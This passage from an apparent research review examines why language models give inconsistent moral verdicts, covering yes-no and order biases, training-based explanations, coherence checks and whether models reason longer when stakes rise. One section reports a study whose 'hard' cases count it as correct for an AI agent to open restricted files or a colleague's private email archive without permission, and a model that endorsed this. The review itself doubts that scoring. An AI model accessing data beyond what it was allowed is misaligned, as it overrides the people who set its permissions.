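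The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. They disagreed only about whether a reply had committed to a course of action. Both found the same clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. Huang checked 120 difficult cases without seeing the classifiers' labels and found the same pattern.

The free-text choices also matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations with free-text data. The correlation was 0.84 even for Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, which had answered "no" to almost everything in the usual yes-no format. In free text, it tended to choose an action in the dilemmas where it rated that action as more acceptable.

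This is good evidence that the models' answers contain a fairly stable ordering of the dilemmas that the usual yes-no format obscures. It fits Elkins and Chun's finding that the word "not" affected one-word verdicts more than the explanations that followed. It is weaker evidence against neutrality, because a model that must decide will usually pick an option. The correlation could also be high even if a model favoured action more in free text than in ratings, as long as it put the dilemmas in the same order. The prompt also didn't suggest either option, as "Should I leave the call?" does. A user who asks that question might still get different free-text advice from one who asks about staying.

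### How far the results apply

Twenty dilemmas is a small sample, and all the statistical intervals depend on how much the 18 usable ones differ from one another. The million-odd answers make each dilemma's estimate more precise but don't broaden the sample of dilemmas. The dilemmas may also have been in the training data, which could make the models' ratings more stable than they would be on unfamiliar problems.

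Huang is the paper's only author, and other researchers have not yet repeated the full set of experiments. Braun's study supports a bias toward answering "no", but not the division into word, position and verdict.

Across versions, the ratings varied most with the choice among "acceptable", "right" and "should". An action can be acceptable without being something one should do, so some of the measured instability may be reasonable. All 24 versions could also share a bias, which averaging would not remove. The ratings' agreement with free-text choices makes a large shared bias less likely.

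The biases can also change over time. Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 some of the same questions in June and August 2026. Anthropic's documentation treats that model name as a fixed version, but the effect of answer order shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while the effect of switching between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. The comparison was small, so the size of the change is uncertain. Data collection ended in August 2026, and nobody has run these experiments on models released since then.

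### What is left for a resource-rational explanation?

According to the resource-rational account, people make conflicting moral judgments because they use a low-effort rule in one case and think harder in another. If a language model switched in this way, its stance should change, which should affect its ratings and free-text choices as well as its "yes" or "no" answers. If its answer changes only when the prompt says "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", the change needs a different explanation. Much of the apparent moral inconsistency in models may therefore not come from moral reasoning.

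How much is hard to say. The label effects that Oh and Demberg found look like the same kind of problem, and some of the changed verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study may be too, because their new versions used different answer labels. But Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed, so the results don't show what happens to a model's stance when somebody adds an emotion, an argument or a self-justification to the story.

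A defender of the resource-rational account could point out that the format matters most when a model is nearly undecided. If two options are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one loses little, so avoiding a crude default such as "pick the last option" may not be worth the effort. This argument is reasonable for low-stakes choices, such as between two similar lunches. In a moral dilemma, however, a model can be undecided because both options are terrible, and a contradictory answer may then matter a great deal to the person who asked.

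The pattern is also weak evidence of optimisation, because any fixed bias toward one answer matters most in close cases, whether or not it saves effort. It is not obvious what effort this default would save, since reversing "yes" and "no" in the instruction doesn't make the dilemma harder to think about.

The stances themselves are a better subject for a resource-rational explanation. Every configuration favoured following the rule in a dilemma called "Robin Hood" and breaking it in a dilemma about killing a tyrant. These judgments stayed the same across changes of scale and wording, so the difference between the cases is stable enough to explain. It could reflect a trade-off between following rules and reasoning that takes more computation, or simply what the models learned to say about each kind of case.

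## Does the training of language models explain their inconsistencies?

A computational-level explanation predicts a model's mistakes from what its developers trained it to do. Text prediction rewards a model for continuing text as people would, and post-training rewards it for answers that people like. Neither directly rewards it for giving compatible answers to related questions, so a model could do very well on both objectives and still answer "no" to "Should I leave the call?" and to "Should I stay?"

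### Why common answers have an advantage

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument of this kind, with an approach borrowed from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Old adaptations can also cause trouble in a new role. People are prone to back pain partly because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. A model that gives moral advice likewise uses abilities it developed for predicting internet text.

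When a model answers a question, its task is to find the answer that is most probable given the question. By Bayes' rule, that probability is:

P(answer | question) = P(question | answer) × P(answer) / P(question)

P(question) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is most probable. P(question | answer), the likelihood, measures how well the question fits the answer. P(answer), the prior, is how common the answer is in text, regardless of the question.

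If only one answer fits, every other answer has a likelihood of zero and the prior makes no difference. But a neural network only estimates the likelihood, and its estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the prior gives more common answers an advantage. McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem, and they expect a system trained on that problem to behave as if it carried out the calculation. They don't claim that models actually carry it out.

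GPT-4 miscounted letters far more often when the answer was 29 than when it was 30, which fits this argument. Suppose a model can't reliably tell a list of 29 letters from a list of 30. For either list, the likelihood is 0.6 for the correct number and 0.4 for the other, and "30" is five times as common in text as "29". The model multiplies each number's likelihood by its relative frequency. When 30 is correct, "30" gets 0.6 × 5 = 3 and "29" gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the correct answer has 88% of the probability. When 29 is correct, "29" gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and "30" gets 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the correct answer has only 23%. The difference comes entirely from the prior, because the model counts both lists equally well.

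McCoy and colleagues similarly predicted that models would do better at whole tasks that are common, because they have had more practice at them. For example, people often hide spoilers online with a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. A shift of two places is no more complex but about 60 times rarer in internet text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did much better on the 13-place shift.

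Training a model to reason weakens these effects. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely hidden messages to 47% for the least likely. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

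The preview dates from September 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models. Some of the effect may last, though, because reasoning tokens are also generated text, and each step can be biased toward likely strings. A model that compares several lines of reasoning may also select the one with the more familiar conclusion.

### What text prediction implies for moral questions

A list of letters has one correct count, but a moral dilemma usually contains good material for both answers. The likelihoods are therefore close together, and the prior has more influence. Bayes' rule also works with odds:

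odds of "yes" = (how strongly the case favours "yes") × (how common "yes" is relative to "no")

Suppose the facts of the roommate example favour leaving the call by 1.5 to 1, and "no" is three times as common as "yes" after questions of this kind. The odds of "yes" to leaving are 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, a probability of 33%. The odds of "yes" to staying are 1/1.5 × 1/3 = 0.22, or 18%, so the model will usually say "no" to both. If the facts favoured leaving by 20 to 1, the same prior would give "yes" a probability of 87% for leaving and 2% for staying, which is nearly consistent. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* uses a formula of the same form, in which a constant bias toward one answer matters most when the stance is weak.

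Labels should affect a model's answers for the same reason that answer words do. "Case 1" and "(A)" are different strings, and a text predictor can assign one a higher probability than the other whatever the case contains. The reversals that Oh and Demberg found after changing the labels are unsurprising on this account, whereas a theory of moral thinking gives no reason to expect them.

The argument also implies that models should handle famous dilemmas differently from unfamiliar ones. If most writers agree about a famous case, a model should give their verdict reliably, and it may repeat that verdict even when somebody changes a detail that ought to matter. Schröder and colleagues found that slightly rewording published scenarios made models agree less with people, which would make sense if the models had partly learned the published versions. However, GPT-4o was inconsistent even on one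 of the most discussed dilemmas in philosophy, sometimes saying "yes" to pulling the trolley lever and sometimes "no". Where writers disagree, an accurate predictor of their text should sometimes give one verdict and sometimes the other, so text prediction can produce random inconsistency as well as framing effects.

### Does text make "yes" or "no" the default?

The argument so far explains why a default answer would matter, but not what that default is. People tend to answer "yes" to questions regardless of the truth, perhaps because agreeing is polite or because they hear "yes" more often. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, used models to help decide between these explanations. If patterns in language are enough to cause the bias, models should have it too.

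Sixteen open models from four families answered factual questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. One set covered general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other included a sentence of context before each question. Without example questions in the prompt, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the first set, but three leaned toward "no" on the second.

Bhatt and Ivanova then measured how much each model preferred "yes" or "no" when given no question, and subtracted this preference from its answers. If a fixed prior caused the bias, the subtraction should have removed it. Instead, the average bias changed direction in three of the four conditions, and in one of these it became slightly larger. In the fourth, it shrank by about 56%. A correction estimated from other questions in the same set removed nearly all of the average bias in every condition.

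Any default must therefore depend on the type of question. The Bayesian argument can then still hold, but it is less informative, because a prior estimated from the same kind of question that shows the bias will always fit.

Braun also based a prediction on the text models learn from. People tend to agree with statements, so models trained on their writing might too. Braun asked five models questions about legal documents in several ways. A neutral version offered two answers, such as "valid" or "void", and other versions asked for "yes" or "no". On the English tasks, all five models chose "no" 31% to 203% more often than the equivalent neutral answer. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

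Braun's conclusion that the models lean toward "no" even when "no" expresses agreement is doubtful. When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen "void", the neutral answer with the opposite meaning. Applying the earlier measure of yes-no bias to Braun's English counts avoids this problem. A consistent model's "yes" rates for "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" should add up to 100%.

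| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Yes-no bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −2 |

On this measure, four of the five models leaned toward "yes", and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. The study is good evidence that the form of a question changes the answer, but weak evidence that models generally favor "no". The counts may even reflect some of the human-like agreement that Braun was looking for.

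### How post-training could create a bias

Post-training could add a default of its own. In a common form of preference training, developers reward answers that raters like but penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends on the reward:

new odds of "no" = old odds of "no" × e^((reward for "no" − reward for "yes") / β)

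The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, β is 0.5, and raters score "no" higher by 0.5 on average because it sounds more careful. After training, the odds are e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of "no". Raters who judge each question separately won't notice that the model also says "no" to the opposite question.

A reward for answering "no" changes the odds in the same way as a prior learned from text, so researchers can't tell from a chat model's answers alone which one is responsible. They have to compare the model before and after post-training.

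In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases and the other two did not, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Because Centaur also went through extra training but didn't acquire the biases, the cause is more likely to be something specific to training a chatbot than extra training in general.

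Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. The comparison can't show which of those efforts caused the biases, because chat training can include both example answers and human preferences, and either could teach a model to prefer inaction.

A base model without a yes-no bias isn't necessarily consistent. If it answered at random, it would say "yes" to each question half the time and show no bias. Base models also need a different kind of prompt from chat models. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which compares moral choices at several stages of training, notes that researchers can only test a base model by having it continue plain text, and that this format gives misleading results for chat models. The paper therefore presents its base-model result as a description,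 not a validated comparison. The format could also explain some of the difference between the Llama versions.

### Evidence for an earlier origin

Other comparisons give post-training a smaller role. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases in general. It scored each model on a set of biases and compared which models had similar scores, to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance differences between training runs. It concluded that pretraining, the stage of text prediction, is the primary cause of the biases.

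This doesn't have to conflict with the Llama result. Many cognitive biases are common in people, so a model can pick them up from human writing. The participants in Cheung and colleagues' experiments showed little yes-no bias, so human writing is a less obvious source of that bias. Omission bias is harder to explain, because people do have it but the base model apparently showed little.

Bhatt and Ivanova's results are a more direct challenge. Half of their models were base models, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, the tuned versions had less yes-no bias on both sets of questions. The Bayesian argument may reconcile this with Cheung and colleagues' finding. If tuning makes a model better at retrieving facts, the likelihood will determine more of its answers to factual questions,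 and the default will matter less. Moral dilemmas remain close, so a default added by tuning would still affect those answers. To test this, researchers would need to give the same pairs of models both factual questions and moral dilemmas.

Model size also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues found less omission bias in the larger model of each family they compared. Text prediction could explain this, since a larger model should estimate likelihoods more accurately and depend less on its defaults. A reward for caution explains it less well, because a larger model ought to learn that reward at least as thoroughly. But developers may not train both sizes in the same way, and "no" always meant inaction in this test, so the result could reflect a weaker bias toward inaction or a weaker bias toward answering "no".

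### Does the word "must" create an obligation?

Training may also make models too likely to infer an obligation from words such as "must". In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) gave models 445 everyday sentences and asked whether each expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as obligations, but 98% after the researchers added expressions such as "must" or "ought to". The figure was also 98% when they added negated expressions such as "must not".

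People respond to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding them to everyday sentences raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

Some of this effect may come from reading the sentences correctly. "You must take an umbrella" does express an obligation, even if nobody has a duty to carry one. When Park and colleagues asked whether the everyday sentences demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost always answered no, with or without "must". The word still affected other models' answers. The researchers also wrote 110 scenarios in which somebody cannot fulfil an obligation, and asked whether the person still had to comply. The added words changed these answers little, and in no consistent direction. They seem to have affected how models classified a sentence more than what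 models concluded about a person's duties.

Park and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning contributes to the effect, because it trains models to follow prompts, which often contain phrases like "you must". But they didn't compare tuned models with base models. Text prediction could explain the effect equally well, since "must" often appears in sentences about rules. A resource-rational account could too, because spotting a keyword takes less work than considering whether a duty exists.

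### Coherence rules as a test

Researchers can also use an ideal solution to test a model without knowing the right answers. Ku and colleagues describe how researchers check a model's probability judgments against the axioms of probability. Since an event A either happens or doesn't, P(A) + P(not A) − 1 should be zero. For two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) should also be zero. When calculated from GPT-4's judgments, these expressions differed from zero systematically, in ways that resembled human errors.

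The second rule also applies to questions of fault. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the narrator of a quarrel is at fault, 0.5 that the other person is, 0.2 that both are, and 0.8 that at least one is. The first two probabilities add up to 1.1 and the last two to 1.0, so the judgments are incoherent by 0.1, regardless of who was at fault.

The first rule needs more care. Leaving the call and staying on it can both be permissible, so the shares of runs in which a model calls each option permissible don't have to add up to exactly 1. But if at least one option must be permissible, they should satisfy an inequality:

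P(says leaving is permissible) + P(says staying is permissible) ≥ 1

If a model calls leaving permissible in 40% of runs and staying permissible in 30%, the two rates add up to 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the minimum of 1. No mixture of coherent views could produce this total, unless some of those views allow dilemmas in which no option is permissible. Even in such dilemmas, leaving is required exactly when staying is forbidden, so a model should make these two judgments equally often.

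Changing the question can narrow down the possible causes of a violation. Suppose researchers ask whether leaving and staying are each wrong, as well as whether each is permissible. A strict moral outlook should produce few "yes" answers about what is permissible and many about what is wrong. A bias toward the word "no" should produce few "yes" answers to all four questions. A bias toward inaction should produce different answers for leaving and staying under both wordings.

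### How much does training explain?

Training can explain some effects that a model's saving effort can't. Replacing "Case 1" with "(A)", or "yes or no" with "no or yes", leaves the dilemma just as hard to think about, but it changes the text the model has to continue. The two kinds of explanation also overlap. McCoy and colleagues define the problem a system solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. A resource-rational account also claims that the system does about as well as it can within those limits.

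The main weakness of training explanations is that they easily fit results researchers already know. McCoy and colleagues could predict which cipher would be harder because one was measurably rarer in text, but researchers seldom have a comparable measurement for moral answers. They can attribute too many "no" answers to training for caution and too many "yes" answers to training for agreeableness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily toward "no", while GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm when it answered with letters. Companies mostly don't publish their post-training objectives, so outsiders had little basis for predicting either pattern.

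The Llama comparison is stronger than an after-the-fact explanation, because the base model could have been just as biased as the chat version. Still, the researchers seem to have asked where the biases came from only after finding them. A 2024 abstract by Cheung, Maier and Lieder describes the biases using two studies, neither of which compares models with and without fine-tuning.

A developer with access to the training data could predict a model's lean toward "no" before testing it. Meta, which makes Llama, could count how often its raters preferred "no" when choosing between a "yes" and a "no" answer, and calculate from that how far the next chat model should lean toward "no". It could then ask that model whether to leave the call and whether to stay.

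## Do language models put more effort into moral judgment when the stakes are higher?

Resource-rational contractualism predicts that people will follow a rule when little is at stake and think harder when the stakes are high. If language models make the same trade-off, they should put more effort into a dilemma when its stakes are raised, and some of their judgments should change as a result. Showing that extra effort caused a change of judgment is much harder than observing the change.

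### An early test

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave two dilemmas to 200 people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. In the triage dilemma, ten patients wait in line to see an urgent care doctor. The usual rule is first come, first served, but the patient at the front never has the worst symptoms. Symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version.

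In the property dilemma, a variation on the painted-door cases, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue.

Each person read one version of one dilemma, so 50 people read each version. They rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 ("very unacceptable") to 7 ("very acceptable"). They also said in their own words whom the doctor should treat first, or how much Hank should pay each neighbour if he took the money. Wu and colleagues asked each model each question 50 times. The table shows the average ratings at low stakes and then at high stakes.

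| Dilemma | Who judged | Following the rule | Breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| Triage | GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 |
| Triage | GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 |
| Triage | Mixtral | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 |
| Property | People | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| Property | GPT-4 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| Property | GPT-3.5 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
| Property | Mixtral | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

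In triage, people on average rated following the line as more acceptable than breaking it when the symptoms were mild, but less acceptable when the symptoms were serious. GPT-4's ratings shifted in the same direction, but it still rated following the line higher when the symptoms were serious. When it answered in its own words, it always chose to treat the first patient in line.

The other two models showed no significant effect of stakes in triage. Mixtral strongly favoured breaking the rule in both versions. GPT-3.5 often failed the comprehension questions or refused to give a number, so it gave a usable rating for only a third of the triage queries about following the rule and a fifth of those about breaking it.

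Fifty repeated answers are enough to show that GPT-4's shift was not random inconsistency. But Wu and colleagues used only one version of each prompt, and they suggest that rewording the prompts could make a model look more or less resource-rational.

### Why half the money suggests bargaining

The payments to the neighbours give some evidence about how people reached their judgments. When the offer was $5 million, a distinct group of participants gave the neighbours about half of the total, or $250,000 each. When it was $50,000, no such group appeared, and more people chose small payments that would roughly cover the damage.

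Wu and colleagues consider an even split characteristic of virtual bargaining, for much the same reasons as in the earlier painted-door experiments. Repainting a door costs the same however much the stranger offers, so someone who only wanted to cover the damage would not pay half of the larger sum. Both sides might accept an even split, which maximises the Nash product for two people who value money equally.

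Nash's theory fits less closely than it seems to, because eleven people are involved. If the stranger needs all ten doors and everyone values money equally, the product of the eleven gains is largest when each person gets one eleventh, so the neighbours would together receive about 91% of the money. Half makes more sense if participants pictured a separate deal with each neighbour, or treated the neighbours as a single party. They may also have thought of half without imagining any negotiation.

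People shifted toward an even split, but none of the models did. GPT-4's payments were mostly small, about enough to cover the damage. GPT-3.5 tended either to cover the damage or to give away most or all of the money. Mixtral almost always gave the neighbours nothing, and its answers showed no sign of taking into account what the neighbours would agree to. Even so, its approval of taking the deal rose by 1.6 points with the larger offer, compared with 0.9 points for people.

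### Stakes change more than the value of thinking

The Mixtral result illustrates a general problem. Raising the stakes makes careful thinking more worthwhile, but it also makes the outcomes more important, and either change could lead to a different judgment.

Suppose two doctors, Ana and Raj, face the triage line. Ana always weighs the good of treating the sickest patient first against the unfairness of skipping the line. She counts the unfairness as 30 points, and the good as 10 points when the symptoms are mild and 80 when they are serious. She keeps to the line in the mild case and breaks it in the serious one, after the same amount of thought each time. Raj makes this comparison only when somebody looks seriously ill, and otherwise keeps to the line. The two doctors always make the same decisions, but Raj thinks less than Ana when the stakes are low.

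Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one the same in both versions. A doctor who cared only about that gap would have no reason to change her answer. But equal steps on a severity scale may not be equally important, because making someone with a severe complaint wait could be fatal, which is much worse than making someone with a moderate complaint wait behind someone with a mild one. Threshold deontology also predicts the shift, without assuming anything about effort.

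Effort is an even less likely explanation for GPT-4's ratings. Wu and colleagues did not measure effort, but they told the models to give each rating as a single number, so GPT-4 could not think for longer when the stakes were high. Its approval of breaking the triage rule still rose by 1.4 points, which makes it more like Ana than Raj in this respect.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on many more dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a choice between honesty and deception, and the researchers varied the penalty for honesty. In one case, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers first measured each model's choice before it could generate any reasoning. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, but the probability of an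 honest answer tended to fall as the penalty grew, so higher stakes changed the answers even without reasoning tokens.

Yuan and colleagues also made the models deliberate for a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64, before answering. Longer deliberation generally made the models more honest, while higher costs had the opposite effect. If the models had responded to higher costs mainly by thinking harder, they should have become more honest.

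This doesn't rule out a policy of deliberating more when the stakes are higher, because the researchers set the length of the deliberation. The stakes were also personal losses, and a model might respond differently to a threat to other people's lives. But the experiment shows that a change in judgment is poor evidence of a change in effort. Sauter and Schirmer found a greater willingness to break rules after they spelled out the good consequences of doing so, and this too is poor evidence of a change in effort.

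### Telling a model when to think harder

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine and colleagues tested whether models could save effort on ordinary cases and think harder about unusual ones. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help write 240 cases about AI agents, then gave the cases to four reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini.

Half of the cases were "hard", meaning that an agent had to break a rule to benefit everyone involved. In one, a research assistant program needs one data point for a grant proposal worth $1 million, but it is in the restricted folder of a collaborator who can't be reached. In the matching "easy" case, opening confidential genetic data would save the program's director about 15 minutes on a footnote, but the collaborator could lose his licence to do genetic research. Levine and colleagues based the correct answers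 on what would benefit everyone, so the answer was "yes" in every hard case and "no" in every easy one.

They tried four kinds of prompt and used the number of output tokens as the measure of cost.

| Instruction to the model | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower | Very few |
| Find the obvious rules and apply them | Nearly perfect | Low | Few |
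| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly perfect | Between rules and negotiation | Between rules and negotiation |

In one hard case, an agent could save a project by retrieving a single work email from an absent colleague's private archive. DeepSeek R1's answer depended on the prompt. It answered "no" when told to give only a verdict or to apply rules, and "yes" when told to simulate a negotiation. It also answered "yes" when it could choose its method, because it judged the situation unusual and the stakes high.

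Any mixture of two methods will tend to produce an intermediate result, so such a result is not impressive by itself. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. Applying rules takes 300 tokens per case and gives the right answer in every easy case but only 20% of hard ones, while negotiation takes 900 tokens and is always right. A model that chose its method by coin flip would average 600 tokens and 80% accuracy. A model that used rules for easy cases and negotiation for hard ones would also average 600 tokens, but with 100% accuracy. The important finding is therefore that the models chose negotiation more often in the hard cases, which would not be expected if they chose at random.

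However, the models had been told in the prompt to apply a rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The result is good evidence that models can recognise such cases and follow the policy when given it, but it doesn't show that they would use it otherwise.

The accuracy scores also depend partly on the experiment's design. The researchers defined the correct answer as the one that idealised bargainers would reach, and the negotiation prompt told the models to treat that answer as the moral one. The rule prompt told the models to ignore other moral considerations, so models using it were bound to score badly where the correct answer meant breaking a rule. A reader who thinks that an AI agent should never open a restricted file without permission would score the same answers very differently.

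The cases don't isolate stakes either. The hard ones have larger benefits, smaller harms and more people who gain than the easy cases, and they also have a conflict between the rule and the agreement. A model could get every answer right by saying "yes" whenever a story mentions a large shared benefit. And if a model used more tokens on the hard cases without being told to, the cause might be that conflict rather than the size of the stakes.

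Models seem to struggle to choose a suitable amount of effort even on tasks with clear answers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, an October 2026 analysis of reasoning models on four benchmarks, reports that models could not reliably choose the effort level from the task description alone. It worked better to start at the lowest effort setting and move to the highest only if the answer failed a correctness check. This simpler approach matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting, at a lower median cost. However, there is no comparable check for an answer to a question about a colleague's private email.

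### Does switching strategies show resource rationality?

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that models trade off effort against accuracy without being told to. Their evidence comes from a logic task with no moral content. In a version of the task with a lamp and some switches, exactly two switches control the lamp, according to a known rule such as "the lamp is on when both switches are on". The model sees a record of trials, each listing the positions of all the switches and whether the lamp was on, and must find the two switches that control it.

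One strategy is to check one pair of switches at a time against the whole record, which requires remembering only that pair. Another is to go through the record trial by trial and cross off every pair that doesn't fit, which requires keeping track of all the pairs that remain. With 3 switches there are only 3 pairs, but with 16 there are 120.

Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such problems to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few switches and shifted toward crossing off as the number of switches grew. DeepSeek R1 also generated more text when there were more switches and trials. Because the training did not explicitly reward saving computation, Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges when models can reason at length before answering.

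Hu and colleagues' most interesting evidence is an exception that occurs when the rule is either that the lamp is on when exactly one of the two switches is on, or that it is on when their positions match. On these problems, the DeepSeek models shifted less and the Qwen models almost never crossed pairs off. They suggest that each trial rules out fewer pairs under these rules, so keeping a list isn't worth the effort.

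A small example casts doubt on that explanation. Suppose there are six switches, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the switches are on:

| Rule | Pairs left if the lamp is on | Pairs left if the lamp is off | Average left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | 3 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Exactly one switch on | 9 | 6 | 7.8 |

The average number of pairs left assumes that every pair is equally likely to be the real one. Under the "both" rule, a lit lamp rules out 12 of the 15 pairs, but the lamp is lit for only 3 of the 15. The average left is therefore (3 × 3 + 12 × 12) / 15 = 10.2. For the "exactly one" rule, it is (9 × 9 + 6 × 6) / 15 = 7.8. Crossing off therefore removes more pairs on average under the "exactly one" rule, where the models avoided it. They may have avoided it because the remaining pairs are harder to keep track of, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure that difficulty separately.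 Lieder and Griffiths warned about this danger, that a theorist can fit the behaviour by adjusting how much effort each computation is assumed to take.

The longer answers are also weak evidence that the models trade accuracy against length. A simple program that checks every pair against every trial also takes more steps on a larger problem, without making any trade-off. To show a trade-off, researchers would have to measure the accuracy and length of each strategy, calculate where the better strategy changes, and see whether the models switch near that point. Hu and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the choices. Its best version used the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, and had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, so much of the variation in strategy remained unexplained.

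The models could also have learned to cross off possibilities by training on worked solutions to large puzzles. Hu and colleagues raise another possibility, that reasoning length might reflect limits on how well a model keeps track of information rather than a deliberate allocation of resources.

For moral judgment, the biggest gap is that Hu and colleagues varied only the difficulty and kept the value of a correct answer fixed. In the resource-rational formula, effort should depend both on how much thinking improves the decision and on how much a better decision is worth. A model that adapts perfectly to difficulty could still spend as long reasoning about a lost umbrella as about a kidney transplant.

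### What makes a model reason for longer?

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of a model's reasoning with the time people take to answer. It tested two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six kinds of reasoning task. Both models used more tokens on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of about 0.89 across task types. They also used more tokens on harder arithmetic, such as adding three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons.

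Raising the effort setting from low to high made little difference to this pattern, and on arithmetic it hardly changed the number of tokens. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that the models learned during training how much to write about each kind of problem.

A policy learned in training could still be resource-rational, since Lieder and Griffiths think people acquire many of their strategies from evolution and experience. But it can reflect only differences that affected training. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. From these rewards, a model can learn that long sums need more steps than short ones. If a correct sum earns the same reward whether it is for a lunch bill or a drug dose, the model has little chance to learn that the drug dose deserves more care.

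Evidence also suggests that models don't always use tokens where they help most. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, from February 2026, tested GPT-OSS-20B on a task that required gathering evidence and then drawing a conclusion. At high effort, the model used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round while gathering evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 while drawing a conclusion. The extra reasoning reduced losses by 3.0 percentage points in the evidence rounds, compared with 10.9 points in the conclusions. Gathering evidence may simply need more text, so this doesn't prove that tokens were wasted, but it does mean that a high token count isn't a reliable sign that the extra reasoning was worthwhile.

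### Effort in newer moral experiments

The most direct test would raise the stakes of a moral dilemma without making it harder, and let the model decide how long to reason. None of the newer experiments does all of this, though several do part of it.

Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, measured how much effort people and models put into judging hate speech. 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post was more likely to violate a policy. Some pairs contained slurs of very different severity, while in others both posts had the same slur or neither had one. People took about 31% longer on the second kind, and the models used 51% to 306% more tokens.

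Davidson's explanation is that people and models rely on the most offensive word if it settles the question, and otherwise look for other differences. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning support this. They mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of cases where the slurs matched and 78% where they differed, and also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs matched. This strategy saves effort, but the extra thinking happens because an easy cue has failed, not because more is at stake.

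People took about 69% longer over pairs of posts without any slurs than over pairs in which only one post contained a racist slur, and the models used between 109% and 1,009% more tokens. It probably matters little which of two inoffensive posts a moderator reviews first, so if stakes were the main influence on effort, the pairs without slurs should have been among the quickest. However, Davidson didn't design the experiment to test stakes, and the participants had no personal interest in the result.

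Token counts for most of the models also fell into two clusters, one low and one high. Switching between a rule that takes little computation and a more demanding mechanism could produce these clusters, but so could a single process applied to a mix of easy and difficult pairs, as Davidson acknowledges.

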